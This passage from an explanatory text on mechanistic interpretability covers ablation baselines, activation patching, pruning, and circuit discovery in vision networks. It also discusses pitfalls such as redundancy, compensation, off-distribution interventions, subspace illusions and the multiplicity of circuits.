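| Replacement for *s* | New value of *s* | Bicycle feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average over all photographs | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Value with the bicycle removed from the photograph | 3 | 2 | 0 |

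When the line feature's value is replaced with zero, the link appears to support the bicycle feature. When it is replaced with the average, the link appears to inhibit the bicycle feature, because this photograph has fewer lines than most. With the third replacement, the link appears to have no effect, because the railings behind the bicycle provide as many lines as the bicycle did. All three results are correct, but each replacement tests something different. The first tests whether the bicycle feature needs any lines, the second whether it benefits from more lines than usual, and the third the effect of the bicycle's own lines.

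A fourth option is to add random noise, as *Metonymic Circuits* did to the features on its paths. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the input with swapping one word for a similar one. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as word swaps did. In GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and noise made one head that helps with the task appear to harm it. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on normal inputs, though they call their evidence tentative.

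The baseline can also change the score of a whole circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the full language model had a margin of 1.14 on one type of label. A circuit of 189 attention heads had a margin of 1.26 when the researchers replaced the other heads' activations with ones from different inputs, and 1.62 when they replaced them with averages. Both margins are higher than the full model's, presumably because the ablation removed heads that worked against the right answer. A circuit with 142% of the full model's margin doesn't reproduce its behaviour faithfully, so researchers should count scores above 100% as errors too.

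In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. For instance, the studies differed in whether they ablated components or links, and in whether they removed the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, so a score of 90% means little unless we know the baseline and what the researchers ablated.

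### Making a contrasting image

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer using contrasting inputs rather than zeros or averages, because the contrast determines what the experiment traces. If we replace "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes, so we trace how the model handles the landmark. We can instead trace how it represents the language by using the same phrase in Italian, which keeps the meaning the same.

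Images have no unit like a word that can be swapped on its own. An object that fills a square of 112 by 112 pixels covers 12,544 pixels and at least 49 of a transformer's 196 patches. Removing the object removes its outline, colours and textures together, and whatever replaces it has its own edges and textures.

Blurring an object removes fine texture and leaves its rough shape and colour. But ordinary blurring also weakens edges, so isolating texture requires a filter that preserves strong edges, like the one Burgert and colleagues used. Blurring an object in a sharp photograph also creates the kind of boundary that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to.

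Masking covers the object with grey or black, which removes everything inside the mask but adds a hard outline. If the mask follows the object closely, the object's silhouette remains visible and may be enough for the network to recognise it. A square mask hides the silhouette but also covers some of the background. Both kinds of mask produce pictures unlike the photographs the network trained on.

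Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible surroundings, such as more grass where a dog was standing. This avoids the hard outline and produces a more natural picture, so it is probably the best of the four for tracing how a network recognises an object. It works poorly for tracing a single low-level feature because all the dog's properties disappear together.

Texture replacement is better for that purpose. If we fill the dog's outline with a texture like brick, a link that carries information about fur should change much more than one that carries information about the outline. Style transfer is too crude for testing a link from fur to "dog", because we would want to replace the texture only within the dog and keep the average colour the same.

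Simple features allow much cleaner contrasts, because researchers can draw the images. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez studied a unit in AlexNet that detects concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, along with matching right-angled corners. The arcs generally excited the unit, and the corners inhibited it. The circuits responsible for arcs at two different orientations shared less than 10% of their connections. The unit therefore seems to detect a circle by combining separate detectors for its parts with inhibition from corners.

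### Pruning in convolutional networks

Those arc circuits came from pruning, which removes connections from a network while trying to preserve some behaviour. Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or faster, then retrain it. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to isolate the part of the network that computes a single unit's activation, so they left the remaining weights unchanged.

They pruned whole kernels, the grids of weights that connect one unit to another. For a kernel that contributes activations $a_{hw}$ at *H* × *W* positions to the computation of a unit *f*, the score is

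$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{hw}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{hw}}\right|$$

They kept the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. They then measured the correlation between the unit's activations on 2,000 photographs before and after pruning. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparser weights, all 896 units they tested had a correlation above 0.99 when half of their kernels were kept.

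Some units needed far fewer kernels. One in AlexNet's third layer depends on 12,864, but 13 were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the original ones. The remaining circuit seems mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although the unit's feature visualisation suggests something much more complicated.

Hamblin and colleagues also separated the two meanings of a polysemantic unit that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. When they pruned a circuit to preserve the response to terriers, it lost the response to cylinders sooner, and vice versa. The two circuits used mostly the same first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. As a control, they split the same pictures at random into two groups, and the resulting circuits were nearly the same. This is good evidence that the unit has two separate mechanisms rather than one that detects a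 subtle property shared by terriers and cylinders.

These experiments test sufficiency, since they preserve a unit's response while removing most of the network. Rajaram and colleagues tested necessity by looking for neurons whose removal eliminates a concept. They scored each link by multiplying activation by slope, much as Hamblin and colleagues scored kernels. They then chose the neurons in each layer with the strongest links to the rest of the circuit. Using 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered every unit in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. In the network trained on composite images, removing neurons chosen for their large weights had almost no effect, and the same was true of neurons chosen at random. So large weights may be a poor guide to what matters on particular images.

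### Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues test individual links in transformers with Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which they adapted from a method for language models. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward steps, and a link carries one node's output through the residual stream to a later node. To reduce the number of links, all the heads in a layer share one input, so a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has about 2,000 links.

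For each class, they start with 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. They use an existing dataset, ForAug, in which software has segmented the object in each photograph and inpainted the gap. The model processes both versions, *x* and $\tilde{x}$. Each node *v* then receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\left[i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the link from *u* to *v* is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Links in the circuit carry activations from the original photograph, and all other links carry activations from the inpainted one.

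All links start in the circuit. Vi-CD switches one link at a time to the inpainted version and measures how much this changes the model's preference for the correct class. If the change is below a threshold, Vi-CD removes the link and tests the next one without it. The final test is whether the circuit still classifies the photographs correctly, which is a different measure from the one used for pruning.

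In ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images, Vi-CD found circuits that had nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the links (about 200). Two other methods estimate the effect of patching from gradients. Edge attribution patching, where "edge" means a link, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, and it did little better than removing links at random. A version that averages the gradient along a path, as in integrated gradients, did better but needed about ten times as many links as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. The pattern was the same in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

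This comparison is strong evidence that simple gradient estimates are unreliable for links in vision transformers. It doesn't show that all gradient methods fail, because it didn't include the corrected slopes that greatly improved the residual replacement model's faithfulness. Vi-CD is much slower, since it has to patch every link at least once.

The accuracy figures may be too high, because the researchers tested each circuit on photographs of its own class, as Anani and colleagues did, and a bias towards that class would raise the score. They partly addressed this by merging the circuits for two classes, and found that the merged circuits could tell the classes apart without further training. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists pruning thresholds for only 20.

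Similar classes had similar circuits in OpenCLIP. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more links with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver or tench circuits, and the revolver circuit was most similar to the rifle circuits.

When the researchers repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of the links that appeared in either, so two circuits of the same size would have 75% to 89% of their links in common. About a third of the links appeared in at least 90% of runs, and using more photographs made the circuits more alike. Links from attention heads were the least stable, which makes it harder to explain how a network combines parts from different patches.

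Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If either of two links is enough, Vi-CD can remove the first one it tests but then has to keep the second. Small differences between samples could change which link it keeps. The researchers suggest treating the results as a range of plausible circuits, which seems sensible, though it means that a link missing from one circuit may still matter in the model.

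In another experiment, steering activations along circuits for misleading text cut the success rate of attacks with large written words from 39.1% to 2.8%.

Vi-CD traces routes through the model without identifying what information they carry. A link from the feed-forward step in block 2 to the attention heads in block 5 carries everything that step writes, which could include edges, textures, colours and positions. Two corgi circuits might share this link because both use a fur feature, or because one uses fur and the other uses the outline of an ear. The inpainted images can't distinguish these cases because they remove the fur and the ear together. They also leave the background unchanged, so a link that carries only background information doesn't affect the test and is left out of the circuit, even if the model relies on it.

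## Why can a hierarchy pass these tests and still mislead?

Suppose a hierarchy for "dog" runs from lines through fur to a dog feature, and every link has passed an ablation test. The hierarchy could still leave out a second route that works as well as the first, or mislabel the "fur" feature. The test may also have put the network into a state that no photograph produces. Researchers have partial remedies, but most need extra experiments, and much of the evidence comes from language models.

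### Two features that can replace each other

Let *s* and *t* be the activations of a shape feature and a texture feature, and suppose both equal 1 on some photograph. A later concept could combine them as min(1, *s* + *t*) or as *s* × *t*.

| Rule | Both present | Shape removed | Texture removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *s* + *t*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *s* × *t* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

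Under the first rule, ablating either feature alone changes nothing, so someone who ablates one feature at a time would leave both out of the hierarchy. Gradients don't help, because the slope is also zero when *s* + *t* is 2. Under the second rule, ablating either feature reduces the concept's activation from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, even though the activation was only 1.

Ablating each feature alone and then both together distinguishes the two rules. But as *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes, the computation this requires grows combinatorially for larger groups. With 500 active features, there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. In practice, researchers have to use the hierarchy to choose groups, for instance by ablating all the texture features together.

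Vision networks do have this kind of redundancy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit barely changes a convolutional network's overall accuracy, though it greatly reduces accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units can represent the same feature.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured the redundancy of whole layers in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which process image patches in sequence. They tested six layers of each kind in the smallest version of the model, removing a layer by replacing its output with its average. Removing one of the 12 layers lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Removing all six attention layers together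 lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate losses. Removing all six Mamba layers together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of theirs.

Applying six disturbances at once might do extra damage regardless of their content. To check this, Kousar and Zia shuffled the channels of each disturbance, which keeps its size but scrambles its content. They used the same shuffle for neighbouring layers so that the disturbances still lined up. Together, the shuffled disturbances caused only 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses for the attention layers and 1.6 times for the Mamba layers. Much of the extra damage therefore depends on what the layers compute.

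Testing pairs would have shown this less clearly. Only nine of the 66 pairs did significantly more damage together than separately. For three of the four strongest pairs, shuffled disturbances compounded almost as much as the real ones.

### Compensation after an ablation

In the table, the texture feature's activation is 1 whether or not we remove shape. A network can also contain a backup feature that becomes active only when another feature fails. Suppose the backup computes *b* = max(0, 1 − *s*) and a later unit adds *s* and *b*. Normally *s* is 1 and *b* is 0. Ablating *s* sets it to 0 and raises *b* to 1, so the later unit's sum is still 1.

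Recording the other features during the ablation would reveal the backup. Holding *b* at its original value of 0 would then show what *s* normally contributes, since the later unit would fall to 0.

In the language model GPT-2, other attention heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed those that copy the correct name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated whole layers and found that later layers compensated. The size of the compensation closely followed the ablated layer's direct effect on the output, but only for the middle layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensated when single attention heads were ablated, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

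Neither result is strong evidence about early features. Researchers usually look for compensation by measuring each component's direct contribution to the output, but this measure is less reliable for components further from the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives this as the reason all the compensating components found so far are in late layers. So a network might compensate for a missing line detector in its second layer without researchers noticing.

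The evidence for compensation in vision models is indirect. Kousar and Zia infer it from the extra damage when they remove a whole group, but they didn't record later layers responding to an ablation. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit is a plausible place to look for it, because its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other. In the simplified formula, evidence of 1 for left and 0.3 for right gives an output of 0.7. Silencing the left evidence lowers the output to 0.3 instead of 0, because nothing inhibits the right pathway any more. We would then underestimate how much the left pathway contributes.

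### Low-level features that every class uses

An edge detector contributes to nearly every class, so ablating it will lower the score for "dog" along with the scores for "chair" and "bus". The fall in "dog" is real but isn't evidence of anything particular to dogs. One remedy is to subtract the average fall in some control classes, as in this invented example:

| Ablated feature | Fall in "dog" | Average fall in control classes | Difference |
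|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edges | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Fur | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Removing the edge feature harms recognition of "dog" more, but the fur feature does more to separate dogs from the control classes. Both kinds of feature exist in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found some units that matter to most classes and others that matter only to a few.

The result depends on the controls. If they were cats and foxes instead of chairs and buses, ablating fur would lower their scores too, and the difference might almost disappear. A small difference also doesn't mean that the dog feature is independent of edges, because subtracting the controls removes the effect of whatever dogs have in common with them, including nearly all the features at the bottom of a hierarchy.

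For a hierarchy that starts from edges, testing the links between features is therefore more useful than testing the features themselves. Path patching from an edge detector to an ear feature leaves the edge detector's other uses alone. Researchers can also use other low-level features as controls. If upright lines on the left of a patch help to form an ear in the proposed hierarchy, then horizontal lines there, or upright lines on the right, should help less, which wouldn't happen if the model just needed edges in general.

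### States that no photograph produces

Suppose we set every line feature in a transformer's third layer to zero but leave its fur and eye features unchanged. No photograph has fur without lines, so the later layers have to process a combination that never occurred in training. If the dog feature's activation drops, the cause may be the loss of line information it depends on, or it may be the unfamiliar combination.

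Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances help distinguish between these explanations. In the smallest MambaVision, shuffled and real disturbances of single layers did almost the same damage, differing by 0.016 points on average. The damage therefore depended mostly on where the disturbance entered the network, and hardly at all on what the layer had computed. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, real disturbances did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so what the layer had computed clearly mattered there.

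The control can be unnatural too. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled one a drop of 10.1. Shuffling may have done so much harm because it can move large values into channels where values are normally small. Replacing a layer's output with its output on another image avoids this problem, but changes the output about 1.4 times as much as replacing it with the average does. In MambaVision, using another image's output did significantly more damage than using the average in seven of the 12 layers, and significantly less in none.

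Even a patch made only of natural values can produce an unnatural state, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for dogs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), with fur on one axis and ear shape on the other. One dog is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 1). Taking the fur value from the first and the ear value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape, patching enough pairs eventually produces a point outside it. They also found that three common kinds of intervention in language models, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, moved activations away from their natural distribution.

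Often this does no harm, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a hidden pathway. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network recognises class A when either of two units is active. They take an activation from class B and add the average difference between the classes, which makes the network output "A". In one of the two cases, however, both units stay at zero, and the output comes entirely from a third unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the patch had worked as intended.

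As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The network then stops answering "A", which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the answer. But in this example that average is exactly halfway between two natural A activations, and the network doesn't recognise it as A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a problem for ablations that replace a feature with its average value.

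Grant and colleagues suggest training interventions to stay close to natural activations. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between the distributions of patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They concede that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Researchers can at least check whether an intervention activates units that are inactive on every photograph in a large collection, and repeat the intervention on many images.

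### Patching a direction the network doesn't use

Patching a direction can be misleading in a way that patching a whole layer isn't. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, researchers change the activation *h* to

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. On input *x*, the units have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x*, and it comes from the third unit.

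Now suppose we run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in the activation from *x* = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is zero on every real input. The patch makes it look as if this direction carries *x* because it uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, creating a pathway that the network never uses.

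Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. They searched the activations inside one feed-forward step for the direction that changed the answer most when patched. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the entire step slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the step's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the effect was 140.7% before removing the ignored part and 127.5% after. An effect above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

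Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the faithful direction. After they remove the part that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the faithful direction would count as an illusion by this check.

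That figure depends on the length of the direction used for patching. The remaining part of the direction is only about 0.45 long, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without rescaling. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the network's output depends on just one direction in the hidden layer. So the check can't separate the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though not quite for the reason they give.

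They also point out that the patch in GPT-2's feed-forward step changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because three components with effects of that size would be enough to change the answer. Both sides agree that a direction can vary with the input in ways that later layers ignore, but they disagree about whether to call the result an illusion or a fact about the network.

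Hierarchies built from SAE features are probably less exposed to this problem. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, not to affect the answer, and many of the vision SAEs are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think illusions are less likely. The problem is more serious when someone searches for a "fur" direction by optimising its effect on "dog". *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers should state openly, including that a patch activates no dormant parallel circuit.

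### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if every intervention works as intended, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every such explanation in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR using two hidden layers of three units each. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

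One search tested every circuit in the network by removing all the units and connections outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The units in each of these circuits could be labelled as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that agreed with the activations, or about 45,500 ways in total. Another search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like the steps of one of the algorithms under intervention. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

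Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but not to one.

These counts overstate the problem for vision models in some ways. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a hierarchy for "dog" has to agree with the network on thousands of photographs. Two circuits also count as different even if they differ by one unit. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But that task also has only two answers, and the layers they searched had at most three units each.

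More interventions can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". As with the fur and face routes in the previous section, a circuit with either unit alone is faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. But setting each unit to 0 in turn rules out both single-unit circuits, leaving only the circuit with A and B.

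Researchers disagree about how much the remaining explanations differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different components but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. It found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of features have the same problem, so we can't yet apply any of these results directly to hierarchies of SAE features.

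Having several explanations of the same circuit is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a circuit must have more than one interpretation, because people can describe it at different levels of detail. For example, "green and round" and "colour and outline" could both describe the inputs to a Granny Smith feature. "Green and round" conflicts with "green and shiny", however, and a test on photographs of apples that are all green, round and shiny can't show which is right. Méloux and colleagues also mention a pragmatic position, that an explanation only has to predict and control the network. Even on that view, the two would need to be tested on a green apple with a matt skin, where their predictions differ.

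### The direction and its name

An intervention changes activations along a direction, whatever we call that direction. Suppose a unit responds to any fine detail that repeats about every four pixels. In the training photographs, most detail of that kind is fur, so we label the unit "fur".

The unit would pass every test described so far. The photographs that activate it most show furry animals, and its activation falls when software replaces a dog with background. Ablating it lowers the dog feature's activation, path patching confirms a direct link between the two, and inserting its activation while the model processes another image raises the "dog" score. It might also reappear each time someone retrained the dictionary. These results are all correct for the direction, but its name is wrong. Because of the name, we would mistakenly expect the unit to respond to a dog on the far side of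 a field, where the hairs are too fine for it to detect, and to ignore gravel with grains four pixels apart.

Controlled images can separate the two descriptions:

| Image | A fur detector | A detector of detail every four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fur with hairs four pixels apart | Responds | Responds |
| Noise with the same frequencies | Doesn't respond | Responds |
| The same fur enlarged threefold | Probably responds | Doesn't respond |
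| Gravel with grains four pixels apart | Doesn't respond | Responds |

Vision scientists have a standard recipe for the noise, which *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Scrambling the phases but keeping the amplitudes gives an image with exactly as much fine and coarse detail as before, but no hairs. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) used 225 synthetic textures and 225 matched noise images to compare units in a convolutional network with neurons in macaques. The usual measure divides the difference between the two responses by their sum:

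$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

If our unit's response is 10 to fur and 9 to the noise, *M* is about 0.05, and "fur" is a poor label. If its response to the noise is 2, *M* is about 0.67, so the right frequencies alone don't produce the full response. It might still respond to grass, wool or human hair, which also have long strands, so researchers would have to test those before calling it a fur detector.

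A similar comparison works for shape. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) measures how much a unit's response varies across a set of shapes and across a set of textures. The response of a unit labelled "round" should vary much more across the shapes than across the textures.

Words may be too coarse for the lowest features. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generated verbal descriptions of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex and tested them by making new images from them. These images excited the neurons more than random images did, both in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in V4, a later one. But language captured precise orientation and spatial frequency less well than the more complex features in V4. A graph of a low-level feature's response at each orientation and frequency would therefore be a better label than "fur" or "line".
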